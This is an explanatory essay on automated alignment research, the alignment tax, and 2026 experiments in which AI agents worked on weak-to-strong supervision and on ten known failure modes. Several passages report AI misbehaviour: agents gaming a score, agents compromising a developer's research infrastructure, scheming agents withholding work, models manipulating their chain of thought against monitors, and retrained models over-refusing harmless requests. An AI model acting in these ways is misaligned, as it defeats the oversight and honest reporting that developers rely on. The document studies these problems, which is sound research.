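# Automated alignment research as a bet that turns an unsolved problem into a compute cost

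## The difference between an alignment cost and an unsolved alignment problem

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when they cannot check its work. Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before moving to the Alignment Research Center, said in an interview with Filan (2021) that an aligned system is trying to do what people want it to do. Because this definition concerns what the system is trying to do, it distinguishes misalignment from mistakes. If a system books a flight to the wrong airport because two cities share a name, it has made a mistake that better knowledge of geography will fix. But a system that books a more expensive flight because its training rewarded commission is misaligned, and making it more capable will only make it better at overcharging.

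A misaligned system does little damage if it isn't very capable. Christiano worried about a world in which machines do virtually all the important cognitive work, which he compared to having ten bad employees for every human. He argued that people could not easily take the work back, because they would have no comparably efficient workforce to give it to, and because the machines would greatly outnumber them and could stop them from trying. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation.

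That concern is most serious for superintelligence. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines this as AI that vastly outperforms any human expert at basically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible, which excludes games like noughts and crosses. He adds that a superintelligent system can still be far less powerful than the most powerful system anyone could build.

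### Where human feedback runs out

Developers align language models largely by asking people which answers are better. In the usual technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first write sample answers for the model to imitate. People then compare answers the model has produced, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. Finally, the developer trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. At each step, someone has to tell a good answer from a bad one.

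OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) acknowledged that the company had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI. It expected its existing techniques not to scale, because people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Suppose a model writes a control program for a power grid that is too long and intricate for any engineer to follow. Raters can still choose between two versions, but they will choose the one that looks right, so training will reward programs that look right even if they are wrong.

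Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, explains the difficulty in terms of ground truth in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). When a person can see the fault in a record of what the model did, the developer can retrain the model and look again. With a system smarter than its overseers, the fault may be too subtle for anyone to catch, and the developer can no longer tell whether retraining helped. Hubinger adds that a model may behave well where people can check it, but for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently where they can't. Carlsmith's earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* treats much of the problem as a matter of coping as people become less able to rely on inspecting the output itself.

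Researchers disagree about how close this point is. Hubinger judged in November 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the field was still working "on easy mode" for the same reason. He reported that, in this easier setting, fairly simple additions to the training data had reduced one family of bad behaviour, which Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, to essentially zero in its tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. Once people could no longer judge what models were doing, he thought, the same work would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at", and he called that problem unsolved.

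Some researchers are more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, and that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The optimists argue that models learn a good deal about human values from human text, and that progress has been gradual enough for developers to fail, notice and try again. The second argument is stronger, but it depends on failures staying visible, which Leike and Hubinger doubt. If the optimists are right, alignment is already a cost rather than an unsolved problem, and the cost is fairly low.

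### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" is researchers' usual term for the extra cost, delay or loss of performance from building an aligned system instead of the cheapest unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, also includes developer time and extra compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The page describes two extremes. At "No Tax", the aligned system performs just as well, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit at all.

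According to the page, Christiano identifies two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can become willing to accept it and hold a system back until it is aligned. Researchers can also reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align, until developers are willing to accept what remains.

Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, splits the tax into three:

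- a performance tax, where the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one;
- a development tax, which covers researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback;
- a time-to-deployment tax, the calendar time it takes to turn a raw model into an aligned one.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had drawn a similar division between performance, cost and date.

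An invented example shows how the three add up. A developer could train an unaligned system for $100 million. The aligned version costs 10% more to train, so the development tax is $10 million. It also ships two months later, and if the system would have earned $15 million a month, the delay costs another $30 million in revenue. Finally, the aligned version is slightly worse at programming. The developer makes up the difference by having it write two answers to one request in twenty and keep the better one, which adds 5% to the compute bill for running it.

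Leike recommends this last conversion for performance taxes in general, since it turns a drop in quality into money. If a model needs T% more compute at run time to get back to the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. Always writing two answers is a 100% tax. (His other example, four answers on a tenth of all tasks, comes to 40% in his post. Counting only the extra answers, as he does in the first case, it comes to 30%.)

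The alignment tax on the first generation of chat models was bearable. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on human feedback, cost 5% to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Some of the tax was negative, since human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. But Leike warns against projecting these figures forward, since at some point more capable models will need different techniques.

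### A tax needs a method

All these figures come from a subtraction:

tax = cost of the aligned system − cost of the unaligned system

Estimating the first term requires a known method. The developer in the example can list what the extra $10 million buys: raters, comparisons and further training runs. Nobody can write that list for a superintelligence, so neither the first term nor the tax can be given a value. Calling the tax infinite would be wrong, because an infinite tax, or LessWrong's "Max Tax", means that alignment is known to cost everything the system is worth. Without a method, nobody knows what alignment would cost, and a cheap method could still be found next year.

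A catalytic converter makes a car's exhaust fumes less harmful. Carmakers know what the part costs and what it does to the engine, so a government that makes it compulsory can work out roughly how much the rule will add to the price of a car. When a disease has no known cure, a health ministry can triple the research budget and get more laboratories and trials, but it will get a cure only if the research succeeds. The cure may turn out to be a pill that costs pennies, since the obstacle was that nobody knew how to treat the disease.

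Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) complicates this contrast. It plots the safety investment that a dangerous technology needs against the technology's capability. For "once-and-done" problems, the curve flattens after someone finds a solution. Error-correcting codes, for example, deal with noisy signals, and fire-resistant materials protect much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. For "ongoing" problems like computer security, the curve keeps climbing because each advance opens new lines of attack. Most real problems have elements of both. A problem that nobody understands well, as Cotton-Barratt suggests AI safety may be, can still be plotted, but its curves for different levels of risk lie far apart. On this view, an unsolved problem is a tax of very uncertain size, and calling it "undefined" is too strong.

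The reply depends on how the chart measures safety. Cotton-Barratt proposes measuring it by inputs, as the level of safety expected from a given amount of work, so that both axes can be in dollars or researcher-months. That is harmless for fireproofing, where more work reliably yields more safety. Using it for superintelligence means assuming that work turns into safety at some rate, however uncertain, and that assumption is what is in dispute. The safety axis has no units without it, but someone who grants it can treat the tax as a wide range of possible amounts and plan around it.

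### The bet

Several researchers and companies want to solve alignment by paying for AI systems to do the research, as OpenAI announced in 2023 and as Leike now describes at Anthropic. They are betting that enough of this labour will produce a solution. The labour can be measured in researcher-hours, each being the amount of research one skilled human does in an hour. If AI systems can do alignment research, developers can buy researcher-hours by paying for compute, and finding the missing method would cost roughly the price of a researcher-hour times the number of hours needed. At an invented $10 an hour and 100 million hours, that would be $1 billion.

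The closest match to this formula in the literature is a condition in Leike's post on the three taxes. He argues that humanity must be able to raise more money, before it is too late, than the total cost of discovering a solution that keeps working however capable AI becomes. He notes that the AI systems doing the research would carry an alignment tax of their own, but would not have to compete with cheaper rivals in a market, so a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times might be acceptable. He also considers the case in which no permanent solution exists and each generation of AI needs new alignment work. If that work would take 1% of the cost of developing the new system, a 1,000% tax on it raises the share to only 11%, as long as the performance taxes of successive generations do not compound.

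X is the cost of discovering an alignment method, and it does not include the alignment tax. Each developer still has to apply the method, which may be slow or may weaken the product. Once the method is known, the tax has a definite size, but it could still be large.

The size of the alignment tax matters a great deal to competing companies. Where customers can switch suppliers easily, Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he grants that the products also differed in other ways. A developer that knows its tax can try to reduce it or have competitors bear it too. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes spending heavily only on the few actions that could end in catastrophe: a hundredfold cost on 0.1%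 of actions adds about 10% to the total. This requires someone to identify those actions first. Competitors can also agree to bear the same tax, or a government can impose it on all of them. Carlsmith argues that the tax need not be zero, only low enough, given the actual competition, that nobody loses control of their systems.

A developer with no alignment method can do none of this. Christiano's two remedies, being willing to pay the alignment tax and reducing it, both assume that a method exists. Without one, the developer can only deploy a system that may be misaligned or hold it back. Carlsmith wants holding back to remain an option, even if that means losing, or long delaying, some of what superintelligence could offer. A firm can tell its investors that alignment will take two more months, but it can't give them a date for a discovery, and a rival may not wait for one. Leike writes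 that if alignment research falls behind the growth of AI capabilities, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be very difficult to coordinate.

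## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and the premises it rests on

Jan Leike suggested a way out of this position in 2022, while working on alignment at OpenAI. People would build one AI system good enough at alignment research, and well enough aligned, to help them align more capable systems, so they would not have to solve the whole problem themselves. He called it an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a start-up can usefully release. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses the term for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

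Leike favoured the plan because he thought people can solve only a tiny share of all problems, and a permanent solution to alignment may lie outside that share. Carlsmith is more concerned with time, because building superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, possibly at short notice, and human researchers are slow and scarce. A system that only matched the best of them in skill could work much faster, and a developer could run many copies. Leike also expected that judging an idea would often be easier than having one. A researcher who can't invent a good training method may still recognise one among a thousand that a model proposes.

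He thought the field had more promising projects than people to carry them out. If AI could do those projects, an organisation with money could make progress on alignment by buying compute, which is the original form of the bet.

Leike did not think the first system would have to be perfectly aligned. It could do research without acting in the outside world or having open access to the internet, and it would be useful even if it shared only some of what it knew, so existing techniques might be enough to align it. Researchers could then use it to align a slightly more capable successor and repeat the process with each new system, which is known as bootstrapping.

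### OpenAI's plans of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI made the idea company policy that August. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, described three lines of work: training models on human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI output, and training them to do alignment research. When an answer is too long or too difficult for people to judge, another model can help by pointing out the answer's faults. In one OpenAI test, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. The plan was for models to eventually do nearly all the research, with people mostly reviewing it.

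Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that there was no known alignment solution that would keep working indefinitely as AI advanced, and that finding one was probably very hard. They aimed instead to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. It would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and they expected such a narrow system to be easier to align than a general-purpose one. But they admitted that this might be wrong, and that the plan would provide little help if even the weakest model useful for alignment research were too dangerous to use without already being properly aligned. They also warned that AI assistance could amplify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant.

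In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the work and align superintelligence step by step. The company planned to align the first such researcher in three steps:

1. Develop a training method that scales. AI systems would help people grade work too hard for them to judge unaided, which researchers call scalable oversight. The team would also study how models trained on tasks people can supervise behave on tasks they can't.
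2. Validate the resulting model, by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process, by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the team's techniques catch the worst of them. A health authority might check a laboratory in the same way, by sending it samples that it knows to be infected.

OpenAI gave itself four years, until the summer of 2027, to solve the core technical problems, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far. In a footnote, it said a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers. If the team did not reach a very high level of confidence, OpenAI hoped its findings would let the company and the research community "plan appropriately". The footnote did not define that level of confidence or commit OpenAI to holding a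 system back without it. In another footnote, OpenAI conceded that future models might be able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

### Who holds the plan now

Leike has taken the plan to Anthropic. In April 2026, he and other researchers announced an automated alignment researcher (AAR), an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues claim that their AAR, which runs on Anthropic's Claude model, "turns compute into alignment progress". Leike had hoped for almost exactly this four years earlier. The team wants to give AARs well-specified problems so that human researchers have more time for vaguer and riskier ones.

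They say automated research is already practical, but limit this claim to problems where a computer can score the outcome. For alignment research more broadly, they think the main difficulty has begun to shift from coming up with and testing ideas to designing scores that automated researchers can improve without gaming them. Their test problem was weak-to-strong supervision, training a stronger model with labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI. They argue that a general solution to it would let researchers bootstrap to problems that no computer can score.

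In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) again chose problems where results could be scored. Their AARs retrained models to reduce ten known kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic presents this work as a way for safety research to keep pace "as AI begins to build itself".

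OpenAI has a timetable for automating AI research as a whole. The Decoder reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, aims to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has met the September goal by its own measurements. Its intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. They also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) describes the system planned for 2028 as one that could choose its own research questions.

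In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the first of OpenAI's three priorities is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem while keeping people involved. He doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. He also writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research, but he considers self-improving AI and automated alignment research more urgent. But he thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

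On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their findings should help show whether OpenAI can trust an AI researcher, but will be less help in judging whether the AI's research is correct.

Google DeepMind is committed to a weaker version of the plan. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote that automated research might speed up AI progress so much that people would have very little time to notice and react to problems. AI might then have to take on more of the safety work. Their approach was "not primarily targeted" at building an AI system that does safety research, although developers could adapt it for that purpose.

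Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, report that this approach has changed little in outline. Their team typically worries about AI that has roughly human intelligence but greatly accelerates progress through other advantages, such as speed. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say the team now works on aligning current Gemini models partly because near-future ones may drive AI research themselves. They also describe AI tools that assist human safety researchers, including a set of agents that reports how a safety technique has changed a model's behaviour and a program called Gram that tests whether models are inclined to commit sabotage. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside directory, lists a DeepMind engineering group for automated alignment research, but neither July post describes one.

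### Automating AI research is a different plan

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to design and build more capable AI with little human help. Fortune reports that some people expect it to produce a breakthrough in alignment too, while many safety experts fear it. OpenAI writes that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." That depends on whether a company gives it that work and whether its skills carry over to safety and alignment.

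Skill at capabilities research may not carry over to alignment research, because the two get different feedback. A team that wants a more capable model can train one, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. An alignment team wants to know whether a model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but it can't safely test this directly on a powerful model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the team has to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and then judge how much the result reveals. They call work with clear criteria for success "crisp" and work that depends on judgement "fuzzy", and they find more fuzzy work in alignment research.

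Pachocki acknowledges that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. OpenAI's research intern is therefore good evidence that agents can write code and run experiments, which both kinds of research need, but much weaker evidence that they can make the judgements alignment depends on. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write for its researchers.

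Leike recognised in 2022 that automating alignment research would be hard to separate from automating capabilities research, because experimental alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same tasks as other machine learning researchers. By the time AI could contribute much to alignment, it might already be automating the research that makes AI more capable. He thought capabilities research would probably be automated anyway, in which case building an automated alignment researcher would not change the overall pace.

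Pachocki sees an advantage in the overlap, since concrete advances in alignment have usually come from general AI progress. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This was impossible until models reasoned in writing. But he also reports that OpenAI can rely on the technique less and less, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Because AI progress is now weakening a tool it made possible, a company could automate AI research completely and still have no method for aligning the result.

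### The argument in five premises

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, call automated alignment research "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence, and they model it as a series of rounds. In each round, people and many copies of the current AI agent study how to align its successor. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment (OSA), an estimate of how likely the successor is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues count the successor as safe if it is not scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which joins the research for the next round. People hand over more of the work each time. The hope is that if every increase in capability is small, each agent will be able to do the research needed to align the next one.

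The intended conclusion is that developers can obtain a method for aligning superintelligence, before they need it, by paying for AI research. It rests on five premises:

1. AI systems can do the research that matters, including the parts that depend on judgement.
2. An amount of this research that developers can afford would be enough to solve the problem.
3. People can tell good results from bad ones, with AI assistance if necessary.
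4. Developers can trust the AI systems that do the research before anyone has solved alignment.
5. Developers will pay for the work, and will do so early enough to use the results.

The argument depends on all five premises. We can see this by assuming that one premise at a time is false in the earlier hypothetical project, where solving alignment takes 100 million researcher-hours at $10 each, or $1 billion in total.

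If AI can't do the research that matters, the $1 billion would be spent on the wrong thing. The agents might run any number of experiments but be unable to work out what would count as evidence that a superintelligence is safe, which would leave that work to the same few human researchers as before. OpenAI similarly expects that in its own laboratory, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, even infinitely fast agents can make the whole project only five times faster.

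The agents might be excellent at every kind of research and still not produce enough of it. Nobody has measured how many hours the work would take, and if the true figure were 10 trillion instead of 100 million, the bill would be $100 trillion, far more than any company could pay. There may also be no permanent solution to find, as Leike allowed in 2022. Either way, the developer would at least know it had failed, as Bowkis and colleagues note of programmes that simply find no solution.

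A developer that can't tell good alignment research from bad could have a solution without knowing it or being able to use it. Suppose its agents propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which one works, 99 have flaws that no reviewer can see, and 900 are obviously wrong. The reviewers reject the 900 but can only guess among the remaining 100, so they have a 1% chance of picking the method that works. Buying another 1,000 proposals of the same quality doesn't improve the odds. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a danger of this kind, in which hidden errors in the research lead the developer to deploy a misaligned system that it believes is safe.

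People can check some results, such as proofs, without trusting the AI that produced them, but checking covers only the work the AI submits. A scheming agent could withhold its best ideas, and it could do damage while it worked, because research agents need access to the developer's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. Even trustworthy agents' work needs checking. Bowkis and colleagues assume throughout their main argument that the agents are not scheming, but they still expect errors that reviewers will miss.

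The plan may also be circular, because researchers must be able to trust the AI that does the research, so they need an aligned AI to find out how to align AI. The plan's defenders reply that the first agent will be weak enough for existing techniques to align. That reply works only if an agent can be useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and Leike, Schulman and Wu were unsure in 2022 whether it could.

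Finally, even if $1 billion would be enough to find an alignment method, someone has to spend it, and early enough for the method to be used. Agents that can do alignment research can also work on making the next model more capable, and the two jobs compete for the same chips. A developer that finds the method after it has deployed a misaligned superintelligence may no longer be able to apply it. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities.

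An argument that needs five premises to be true can be weaker than it looks. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would hold only about 33% of the time. But the premises are not independent. More capable agents make it more likely that AI can do the necessary research, and they may reduce the amount that developers have to buy. But their work may also be harder to check, and the agents themselves may be more dangerous if they are misaligned. This is why the later rounds of bootstrapping cause the most concern. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Bowkis paper and has since cofounded the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they would survive the transition beyond human-level AI.

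Even if one of the premises is false, people might solve alignment themselves, or it might turn out to be as easy as the optimists think. Automated research could also be worth doing without producing a solution. Carlsmith considers cases in which neither human researchers nor an alignment MVP can solve the problem in time, and argues that automated research would still be extremely useful for producing evidence of danger. A government deciding whether to make every developer hold back would want that evidence.

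## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

The plan's first premise is that AI systems can do the research that matters, including the parts that depend on judgement. Anthropic tested part of this premise in 2026 with two studies in which AI agents worked on alignment problems largely on their own and a computer scored every attempt. Agents did much worse in a third experiment, led from Princeton University, which gave them research questions that no computer could score.

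### Weak-to-strong supervision

The April study, by Wen and colleagues, was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small language model stands in for people and a larger one for a superhuman AI. The small model, or teacher, labels examples and gets some of them wrong. The larger model, or student, trains on those labels. A student that only copies its teacher will repeat the mistakes. But the student may already know more about the subject than the teacher, in which case even flawed labels might be enough to get it to use that knowledge.

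The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the gap is 20 points. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 19.4, for a PGR of 0.97.

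In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, so both were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods adapted from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The researchers kept the correct labels out of the workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its student's predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. After five days, or 800 agent-hours, the best method had reached a PGR of 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

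The contest favored the agents. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code for those methods and could also invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many times as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set work more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Part of a score reached this way comes from picking whatever happens to suit those particular examples. Some agents also gamed the score, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The size of the agents' lead is therefore hard to interpret, and it is more useful to ask whether their methods work elsewhere.

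### How one of the discovered methods works

One of the agents' methods, called EM Posterior, had a PGR of 0.78. It treats the teacher as a witness who is more reliable on some questions than on others, and it works in five steps:

1. Before any training, ask the student which of the two answers is better. Repeat the question with different wording and with the answers in the opposite order, and record how strongly the student leans each time.
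2. For each example, note how confident the teacher is, how far the student leans, how much that lean changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree.
3. Use these clues to estimate how often the teacher is right on examples of each kind. The method does this without correct labels, by finding the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the student's lean, using Bayes' rule, to get a corrected label in the form of a probability.
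5. Train the student on the corrected labels. Then use the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and correct the labels again. The method goes through this step twice.

Suppose the teacher prefers answer A, while the untrained student gives A a 30% chance of being better. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one, Bayes' rule gives A a 39% chance, so the corrected label favours B. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, A's chance rises to 79% and the teacher's label stands.

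A statistician would recognise every part of this. Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive but call a few alien. Some ideas succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

### Whether the methods transfer

The researchers tested two of the methods that agents had found on the chat task on two new tasks: judging whether maths solutions were correct and judging whether computer code was correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not its design. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, with the code score still double that of the human-tuned methods. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It depended heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code than for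 maths.

In a harder test, the team tried one method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The best configuration improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported in its headline that the results had "vanished in production".

The Decoder and Anthropic describe the method in this test as the agents' best, but the technical write-up identifies it as EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78, and reports no production trial of the method that scored 0.97. According to the write-up, the method probably failed because Sonnet 4's untrained model barely leaned either way on the production data. If the student's lean is close to 50%, Bayes' rule just returns the teacher's label, so the method corrects almost nothing. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the lean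 too crudely, since they asked only for a one-letter choice without letting the model reason first.

In the study's only production trial, the one method tested failed. This is weak evidence that the agents' discoveries are useless at scale, but the study has no evidence that they work at scale. The researchers concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data. A method that has to be rediscovered for every new model is much less useful for supervising a superintelligence than one that carries over.

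### What the human directions added

Researchers helped the agents that reached 0.97 by giving each one a different, deliberately vague direction at the start. For instance, they suggested that one use tools for examining a model's internal workings and that another change how much weight the training gave to different examples.

Nine other agents worked without these suggestions. They quickly settled on a few similar ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. The researchers tracked this convergence by sorting every idea into one of eleven families and measuring how evenly the agents were spread across them. These nine agents made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human result.

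More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. In earlier development runs, the team prescribed a fixed order of work, from proposing ideas through planning to full training. Agents without a fixed order did better because they could run a quick experiment first and commit to a long one only if the idea held up. Giving agents a large pool of specific, ready-made ideas also worked badly.

Anthropic suggests that running a very large number of experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense experienced researchers have of which ideas are likely to work. The results from the two groups of agents support this only in part. The group whose experiments lacked variety did far worse despite running many of them, and the other group's variety came from a short list that people had written.

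### Ten known alignment failures

The August study, by Chen and colleagues, was closer to everyday work at an AI company. Its agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to retrain small open models, with two to seven billion parameters, to stop misbehaving in a particular way. Five agents worked in parallel on each type of misbehavior for up to 48 hours.

Four other agents first surveyed the research literature. Each of the five then repeatedly read the survey and the latest scores, proposed a method, and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing its results. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could not use a stronger model to write training examples, so any improvement had to come from the method.

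For each failure, the score combined three to five public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues first calculated a closed fraction for each one:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time and retraining raises this to 80%, the method has closed half of the gap to a perfect score, so it scores 0.5. This measure is similar to PGR, except that PGR uses the best result of a real model as its ceiling.

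They then combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 0.33, but its geometric mean is zero. Even if the third score rises to 0.05, the geometric mean is only 0.23. An agent therefore can't do well by mastering the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

One team of agents worked against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others that measured the same failure. The negative figure means that the retrained model did worse than before.

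With the full sets of benchmarks, the agents improved the score for all ten failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the same paper, give the best result for each:

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
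| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
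| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Tests the agents had not seen

For each failure, the researchers held back one benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The team also applied its chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and the improvements persisted, though the largest model had only about 14 billion parameters.

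The cleanest check was an audit with Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents a situation, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues had used the held-back benchmarks to choose between the leading methods, but they had not used Petri to make any choices. In the audit, the retrained models behaved better on almost every type of failure.

The size of the improvement varied considerably. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. In three-turn conversations, the winning method cut the score for prompt injection from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it cut the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the rankings did just as well. The agents' later progress on the deception benchmarks apparently did not improve honesty further in the audit, but the researchers treat this as an open question because they tested only four methods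 per failure.

All ten winning methods passed the study's capability check, which failed a method only if the model became clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. However, all ten models scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check used too few questions to distinguish drops of that size from chance. If the drops are real, they are a performance tax of the kind described earlier, and a commercial developer would probably consider 10 points a large loss for fixing one failure.

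The same trade-off appeared when Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week on all ten safety problems at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best acceptable method scored 21.6 on a combined measure. Another method scored 48.0, but the researchers excluded it under their rules because the retrained model had started refusing harmless requests. Excessive refusal, which is an easy way to make a model look safer, was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

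### The comparison with human researchers

For a human baseline, the team paid 28 people to submit ideas. These people had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team turned the ideas into code and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

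The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. For jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. For sycophancy, the agents closed 26%, compared with 12%.

However, the people had to submit a finished plan without ever seeing a score and could not revise it, while the agents tried around 150 methods for each failure and learned from every result. Chen and colleagues say this is why they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

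Taking the best of 150 results also inflates the agents' score. Suppose every method truly closed 50% of the gap, but each measurement was typically off by five points in either direction. The highest result would be around 63% through luck alone. The held-back benchmarks and the audits make it very unlikely that luck explains the whole improvement, but the percentages in the table are probably somewhat too high.

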